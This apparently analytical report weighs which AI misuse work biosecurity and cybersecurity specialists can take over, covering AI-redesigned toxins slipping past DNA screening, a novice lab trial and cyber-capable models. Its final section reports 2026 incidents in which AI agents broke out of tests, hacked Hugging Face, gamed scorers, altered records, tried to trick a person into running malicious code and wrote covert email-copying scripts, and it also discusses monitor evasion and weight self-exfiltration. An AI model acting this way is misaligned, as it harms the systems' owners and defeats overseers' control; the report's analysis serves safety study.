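Laboratories can order custom DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that responsible suppliers compare each order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening at this stage is a good way to stop an attack, because a design on a computer cannot harm anyone until somebody makes it.

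Most of this software checks whether a sequence resembles a known hazard. AI protein-design tools can change a protein's sequence substantially while preserving its shape and perhaps its function. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worried that someone could use such tools to get a dangerous order past the screeners. He and two colleagues used AI to rewrite a toxin and sent the resulting sequences to four DNA companies. Virtually all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

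A much larger study followed in *Science* in October 2025. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that the screening software could not reliably detect proteins redesigned in this way. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the team generated more than 75,000 variants. The team then worked with the software's makers on patches. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

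The improvement is large, though the 97% is not directly comparable with the near-total failure of the first small test, which used different sequences. The remaining 3% is also hard to interpret, because the variants were computer predictions and some of those the software missed might not work as proteins. Someone who placed repeated orders to find a gap would also give suppliers repeated chances to notice.

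Like security researchers who find a flaw in a program, the team got the problem repaired before describing it in full. Microsoft Research calls this a "cybersecurity-style response" and says the project also changed how peer review worked. When Horvitz presented the early results at a workshop in October 2023, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised him not to distribute the paper. Suppliers' software already had the patches when the *Science* study appeared two years later.

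In July 2026 much the same team published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a harder test of the patched tools. Two of the four tools held up without any change, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. A separate laboratory study, using harmless proteins, suggested that present design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the patched software. Even so, Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, but no version is ready for use.

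Either profession would have struggled to do this alone. The 2026 team included people from Microsoft, two DNA manufacturers, several makers of screening software, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva. The screening specialists knew which proteins were dangerous and how their software worked, and the AI researchers knew what the design tools could do and thought to try them on that software.

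The study also found a danger that chatbot safeguards would not have prevented, because the design tools were open-source and no API safeguard applied to them. Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it keeps some of its value after a dangerous ability spreads to open models.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on how much language models help untrained people in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

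For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked by themselves on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose materials that did not cause disease and kept the tasks separate so that completing them all would not produce anything dangerous. They gave participants safety training but no laboratory instruction. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

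The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). This is no evidence of a difference in either direction, and poor evidence that there was none. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a trial would need roughly 900 people to have a 90% chance.

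After the main result, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect and even some hindrance, but the estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they stopped. A modest benefit seems the most likely explanation, but this analysis deserves less weight because it was not planned in advance.

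The models' high scores on written biology tests had suggested they would help more. Participants often struggled to get accurate answers from them, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices could not tell when an answer was wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that they were missing something.

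The result applies to the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model than a novice because he could spot its errors. But the researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the trial did not test the step at which DNA screening would hinder an attacker.

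The trial relied mostly on biologists. Ten of the 12 authors worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial required a suitable laboratory, tasks that resembled dangerous work without being dangerous, and people able to judge the results. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts approved publication after considering the risks.

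AI developers supplied models with the safety classifiers switched off, which the biologists could not have done themselves. With the classifiers on, a poor result might have shown only that they worked. The paper's acknowledgments list 15 people at six AI companies who helped design and run the trial. One of the two senior authors worked at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one of the three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded. The trial thus took some time from people who work on AI risk, but far less than running it themselves would have.

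### What biosecurity bodies can take over

Biosecurity bodies are well placed to assess biological threats. This assessment involves deciding which organisms matter, which steps stop most people, and whether a model's answer would get a novice past one of those steps. A virologist could judge this with access to the model and some help in questioning it, whereas a good machine-learning researcher would need years of training.

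Order screening also belongs mainly with biosecurity specialists, since the suppliers, databases and customers are all in their field. They will need AI specialists to keep testing the software and to build tools that predict function. But this is research on proteins, and the people who can do it probably trained in computational biology rather than in alignment.

Detecting outbreaks, developing vaccines and preparing hospitals need even less from AI safety researchers, and would be worth paying for against natural epidemics alone.

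For safeguards inside the model, biologists can help write the rules for AI companies' classifiers and try to break the classifiers. But they cannot install a classifier on a company's model, read the model's internal activity, or decide how many honest customers the company is willing to refuse. Biologists can also say which papers are dangerous, but only the developer can leave them out of the training data, and it has to do so before it trains the model.

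Developers also control access to unreleased models. A biosecurity body that receives a model on the day of its release can warn the public but cannot affect the decision to release it. Earlier access would not fully solve this problem, because a trial like Hong and colleagues' would take at least eight weeks. A company would have to hold the model back for that long or rely on quicker tests, such as written questions, which seem to overestimate how much a model would help a novice.

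Leaving some misuse work to biosecurity specialists frees fewer alignment researchers than one might hope, because few of them would have written screening software or run a cell-culture laboratory anyway. Biosecurity bodies mostly cannot take over the misuse work that does require alignment researchers' skills, such as training classifiers and building monitors.

Better defences outside the model can still reduce the need for more work on its safeguards. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model's safeguards fail to stop 10% of attackers and DNA screening fails to stop 20% of those. Then 2% get past both. If better screening halves its failure rate to 10%, only 1% get past both, and any further improvement in the model's safeguards will prevent half as many attacks as it would have before. This calculation assumes that every attacker has to get past both defences and that the two fail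 independently. Under those assumptions, an AI researcher choosing between safeguards and alignment has somewhat more reason to choose alignment each time biosecurity improves.

### Weak demand and uneven law

The main commercial obstacle to screening is that DNA suppliers gain little from it. Gammack, an executive in the industry, writes that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, while a supplier that skips it may win the order. An AI company that helps with an attack will be named in the news, but a small DNA supplier may reasonably expect that nobody will trace an attack to it.

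This is why responsible suppliers have asked for regulation. In June 2026 several of their leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Signing places very little burden on an AI company, since the DNA suppliers would do the screening, but the company's support may help persuade legislators.

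*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* noted that, as of 2024, no country legally required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The United States has since introduced a partial requirement. Its policy of 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with approved software, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding, and the violation can count against their institution.

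The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, so a supplier that serves only such customers need not change its practices. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. California is considering its own requirement.

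*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that the UK and the EU have also put forward guidance or legislation on screening. The UK's 2024 guidance is voluntary, while the European Commission proposed legislation, the Biotech Act, in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. That would work better if the rules covered the whole American market, not just the part that depends on federal grants.

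### Money, secrecy and the pace of new models

The American policy also requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write the standards and test the screening software, "subject to the availability of funding". In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubted whether the money would arrive in time. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening only one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

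Charitable grants already pay for some biosecurity work, and the shortage may be a good reason to give more. A grant for testing DNA screening software is less likely to replace a company's own spending than a grant for classifiers, because DNA suppliers have little reason to pay for the testing themselves. Funding this testing would also leave machine-learning researchers free for other work.

Secrecy makes biosecurity work harder to share than alignment research, where researchers can usually show one another their evidence. Wittmann and colleagues did not publish the detailed data behind their 2026 test, and researchers who want it have to apply through IBBIS. This is a sensible precaution, but it means few people can check the results or build on them. Secrecy also makes it harder to decide how much effort misuse deserves, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a specialist's alarm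 rests on strong evidence that is too dangerous to publish or on a guess.

New models also arrive faster than biologists can study them. OpenAI and Anthropic each released one during Hong and colleagues' trial, and the participants switched to them partway through. The results came out six months after the last session. Tools that design biological sequences are also advancing quickly. In April 2025 the US National Academies said AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. By September researchers had published the first working genomes written entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria, according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats. Existing screening can still recognise those genomes because they closely resemble natural ones.

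The government's timetable is slower still. The White House issued its screening policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order, and the policy calls for a review at least every four years. Biosecurity bodies can't track individual models on that schedule, but they can keep up with screening software if someone with early access to new AI tools keeps looking for flaws. The software's makers patched the last flaw fairly quickly once they knew of it. Vaccines and hospital preparations take longer, but they depend much less on which model an attacker used.

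## Cybersecurity specialists and AI misuse

Cybersecurity specialists deal with attacks every day, unlike biosecurity specialists, who prepare for attacks that hardly ever happen. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. The response over the next seven months is good evidence of how much work people outside AI safety can do on cyber misuse.

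### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

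In May the institute published results for a later version, which finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good models would show a gap this large in the later one's favour about 18% of the time. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. This makes a real improvement more likely.

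Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a careful organisation, because nobody was defending the networks, the model started with network access, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

The institute also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of them.

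### Early access for defenders

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

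Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had quickly found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

By October, Anthropic had reported that its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own search of open-source software found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these were serious. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations supplied data and that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far. That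 is about seven patches for every hundred known flaws, although one patch can fix several.

OpenAI began a comparable programme, Daybreak, in May. Most defenders who pass its checks use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and a smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses less and is better at security work. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI still verifies applicants, but it has tried to reach more of them. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, it is offering $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and the maintainers of open-source software.

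The head start that Glasswing gave defenders is hard to measure. GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) dates its release to late April, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that kind within 6 to 12 months. A company can search its own code in a few months, but that is probably not enough time for everyone who uses the software to install the repairs.

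### Why cybersecurity can take on more of the work

Cybersecurity already has customers, because a bank that loses money to hackers has good reason to pay for protection. A DNA supplier, by contrast, gains little by screening its orders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) shows the logos of more than two dozen security and consulting firms, including Cisco, Cloudflare and IBM, that can build OpenAI's models into what they sell. These firms already employ people who can judge whether a flaw is real, and they can charge for the work, so a charity that paid for it would mostly be saving them money.

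The industry also has settled customs for handling dangerous information. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's makers privately and publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic was able to adapt this custom for flaws found by its models, and its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), was in place a month before it announced Glasswing. By contrast, the team that found the gap in DNA screening had to work out much of its procedure as it went along.

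Defenders can learn from frequent small attacks whether their measures work. Suppose a security firm's customers suffer 40 break-ins a year and a new defence cuts this to 20. If the defence had no effect, a fall this large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand years. Defenders would learn far less from one attempt at biological terrorism every ten years. A real firm would be less certain that its defence caused the fall, because attackers change their habits for other reasons. Small break-ins are also a poor guide to what a hostile government might do to a power grid.

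Vendors' data do not yet show the feared wave of attacks. Brinqa, which sells software for managing security flaws, describes September 2026 as another month in which discoveries of flaws hit a record while exploitation stayed flat. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 entries from Anthropic in the main public catalogue of flaws, and reports known attacks using only two of them. Software makers may have repaired the flaws in time, or attackers may never have wanted them. These figures are weak evidence about attacks that nobody has noticed.

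Tools for finding software flaws are directly useful for defence. An owner who finds a flaw can fix it, and once users install the fix, no attacker can exploit that flaw, even with an open-weight model. Biologists cannot remove a weakness from the human body in the same way. Early access to these tools therefore lets defenders permanently remove some dangers during the delay that safeguards provide.

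### Where repairs fall behind

The slow part of the work used to be finding flaws, but now it is checking them, reporting them and writing patches. Anthropic's public count of flaws in open-source software shows how large the backlog has become. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, records the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

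| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between the two dates, the number awaiting a patch tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day in that period, while Anthropic reported about 21. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more. Some of the 4,458 reports will turn out to be mistaken or trivial, and Anthropic says it probably misses patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Even so, another 30,000 or so possible flaws were still awaiting review.

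Many of the people who have to write these patches are volunteers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

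Poor reports waste some of this time. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Claude also seems to overstate how serious flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

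Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and so has an interest in the subject. He also found that Anthropic's own records are inconsistent. In November its dashboard showed 629 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger marked only 217 as fixed. From September to November the first figure rose by 208 and the second by 15. By either count, far fewer flaws had been fixed than found.

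Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. For open-source projects, OpenAI pays security researchers to check findings and prepare patches before a maintainer sees them. By October this effort, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, had found 858 issues in 41 projects and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. These projects mainly lack security engineers' time, which a funder can pay for without taking anyone away from alignment research.

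A patch protects only those who install it. Hospitals and factories may run old machines that they cannot easily update or switch off, and attackers can learn from a published fix that older versions have a weakness. AISI therefore advised organisations to take the ordinary steps of installing updates, controlling access, and keeping good logs. Some of these measures help even when no patch exists.

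Defenders also depend on AI companies and governments for access to the best models. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that individual researchers cannot apply for the level that allows simulated attacks, and that the US government helps to vet organisations for the highest level. Access can also end suddenly. In June a US export-control directive suspended all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They were still unavailable when OpenAI expanded Daybreak later that month, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*. By October defenders could apply to use a successor, Mythos 5.1, but a power company that relied on the suspended models for its defences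 would have needed a substitute in the meantime.

### The work that still needs AI safety researchers

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) lists the work that remains to be done in AI security, which it defines broadly enough to include protecting models from theft, using AI for defence, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. The security firm Irregular published the agenda with co-authors from RAND, Redwood Research and other organisations. Fourteen people at a workshop scored the possible priorities, and seven others judged how difficult each would be.

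A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, followed by better sharing of information about incidents. A shared collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only incident sharing and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents ranked in the top ten on both lists. Irregular notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

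Irregular sells security testing to AI companies and helped design the ranking method. Standards for that kind of testing, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness, could bring it more business. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. So few people scored the items that the exact ranks deserve little weight, but the list still helps show who could do each job.

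Much of the work on AI misuse is for officials and security engineers. Diplomats and lawyers can design a deterrence strategy, and security firms already share reports of attacks. An alignment researcher would add little to either.

AI safety researchers are more useful where the work requires changing or closely studying the model, such as building safeguards that stop attackers without stopping defenders. In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. It later tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, five times each. Ordinary safeguards stopped the model at the first request in all 50 trials. The model completed four trials with the lowest level of special access and 34 with the middle level, which permits simulated attacks. The safeguards evidently distinguish between levels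 of access, but these trials do not show how well they would work against someone trying to disguise an attack, or how often they interrupt honest work.

Another task is building harder tests. AISI is developing simulations with active defenders because, if a model beats an undefended network every time, the institute can't use that test to tell whether its successor is more dangerous. Designing these simulations requires people who know how to get the best performance out of a model and others who know how real networks are defended.

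Protecting a model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, reduces both misuse and misalignment risk. Someone who steals them escapes the developer's monitoring, as users of open-weight models do, but with a more capable model. For such reasons, the online essay *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI* puts preventing theft from leading AI companies at the top of its proposed research. A misaligned model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would also escape monitoring, and the developer could no longer shut it down. Strict limits on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights would hinder both the thief and the model. Lahav and Nevo argue in *The AI Security Landscape* that security is needed to keep people from simply bypassing other safety measures.

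Two ways of protecting weights made the agenda's top ten for importance: specialised tamper-resistant hardware, and computing methods that protect the weights while the model runs. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar pattern for several kinds of computer security. Companies have a strong commercial reason to guard weights that cost billions of dollars to develop. However, Gekker and colleagues argue that keeping out a hostile government costs more than any one company can justify, so public money for that purpose is less likely to replace what companies would have spent anyway.

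Security engineers can do most of this work too. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, a forum post, describes a division of labour in which a policy organisation such as RAND sets the goal, a technical company develops a solution, and others adopt it. AI safety researchers are most needed to work out what a capable model could do from inside. Unlike a human thief, the model is already running on the developer's computers and may be writing some of the code that guards them. The agenda ranks the study of such attacks fifth for cost-effectiveness. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop a misaligned model from using the access its developer had given it to do harm without leaving those computers.

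## The agent break-ins of 2026 and what they changed

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Cases at other developers soon became public. Together, these incidents make it harder to treat misalignment as a later problem than misuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. The company uses such tests to find out what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had got round both restrictions during training in May and June, and did so again on 8 July. Most of this behavior came from a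 research model that the company never planned to release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators, working from the agents' actions, thought the agents were after the answers to the test. METR could also read the agents' reasoning, and judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Most could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they had found it. It did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

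For METR's inquiry, three investigators, including Ryan Greenblatt, spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential material. The number of agents involved in the break-ins is therefore more certain than their motive.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice anything wrong until 19 July, and by then agents had also taken administrator control of one of its research clusters. The damage was far from catastrophic, but that was partly because Hugging Face acted before OpenAI knew of the break-in.

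On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three tests run by an outside partner, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions by both companies' agents in its own tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) also lists a case at Meta.

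In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 of the agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for confidential data. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

### Misaligned agents or a badly contained test

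The case for calling the July attack misalignment is that the agents knew it was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted permission it had no right to give. A few refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active before the attack soon joined it. OpenAI says four patterns contributed to the attack: cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Cheating and unauthorised communication had grown more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

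The other reading is that the people who ran the test were at fault. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group. OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses for its public products. When it later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and software to the same test, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. It also found that its existing monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if they had been running.

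This disagreement is now before a court. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state has not proven its allegations, and OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge.

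Both readings can be true, since poor containment explains how the agents got out and misalignment explains why they tried. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own incidents this way, blaming a failure of operational security and two faults in the model. Claude may have explained away evidence that it had reached the real internet, and it was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company adds that it had wrongly told Claude there was no internet access, which may have led the model to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

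Better containment would not remove the tendency. A hundredfold reduction, applied evenly to the 700 attackers in July, would have left about seven. Those seven might never have found one another, but they could still have done damage.

Anthropic also tested where the tendency comes from by training a model on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Some misalignment of this kind therefore seems to come from faulty training tasks. Engineers can find and repair such tasks, which makes this problem more tractable than a model with hidden long-term aims. The July attack is weak evidence about models with such aims.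 The agents METR studied altered records to fool an automatic scorer, but METR found no sign in their reasoning that they were trying to fool people. It did not investigate whether they would have done something worse.

### The assumed order of the risks

The break-ins show that misalignment can cause lesser harm before catastrophic misuse occurs. They do not refute the forecast that catastrophic misuse will become possible first, because neither kind of catastrophe has happened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers these events already a significant loss of control and says they could easily spread to financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

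Working on misuse first also has a practical difficulty, because even a laboratory that cared only about misuse would need to do some work on control and alignment. Developers need to test hacking ability to decide how strong their safeguards against misuse should be, and anyone who runs such tests has to make sure that a capable agent stays inside them. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the British institute's incidents all occurred in tests of this kind, with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off.

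Misalignment can weaken misuse safeguards. The model that Anthropic trained on faulty environments would give advice on making bioweapons if it expected a grader to favour that. Misuse safeguards may also cause misalignment. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company thought the behaviour might come from training models to resist prompt injection, which is mainly a defence against human attackers.

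These events are a good reason to do some alignment work now, such as training agents to stop when a task is impossible, but a much weaker reason to change estimates of when an AI system could take over the world. The July agents were trying to get a passing score, and there is no sign that they were trying to keep control of anything after the test ended.

### Where the companies moved their effort

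The table lists the main changes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described. Several came before the July attack.

| 2026 | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could check them |
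| From April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Exposure to attack was growing faster than defences |
| July–August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and the abilities of a coming model |
| After the July disclosures | Anthropic | Paused outside cyber tests, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its own incidents |
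| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |

Anthropic began moving the 150 engineers in early April, after deciding that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's own use of agents had outgrown its monitoring. The move was not a response to the break-ins. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. The effort also missed the tests where the company's incidents occurred, because Anthropic had paid too little attention to tests, especially those run by outsiders.

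*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes OpenAI's first pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber danger in the company's safety framework. Other research continued, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The most resource-intensive lasting change may be that OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment but did not say how many.

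OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This is a step towards a safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's August post lists safeguards and kinds of evidence. A full safety case would also have to explain why they were sufficient for a particular model, in enough detail for a critic to find any weak step in the argument. That will be harder for misalignment than for misuse, because a model may recognise the tests that supply the evidence.

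OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after having teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses, which they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

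Most of this effort went into security and monitoring, which help against thieves and hackers as well as misaligned agents. The alignment work mostly targets failures that have already occurred, such as cheating on broken tasks and trusting instructions from other agents. None of the listed changes pays for the slow theoretical research that Soares wanted people to start early.

### Whether preventing small failures achieves much

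One argument made after the break-ins is that companies, governments and the public put more effort into safety when they are more worried, and that their worry comes from visible failures. If so, a project that prevents a small failure also prevents the response to it, and may achieve less than it seems to. This differs from crowding out because the project can reduce what others do later even if no company would have paid for the same work.

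Suppose a charity spends $5 million on making a company's tests more secure, which cuts the chance of an embarrassing break-in next year from 60% to 30%. If a break-in would have led the company to spend another $50 million on safety, the charity has added $5 million but reduced the company's expected spending by $15 million (30% of $50 million). These figures are invented, but they show how a successful project could reduce total safety spending.

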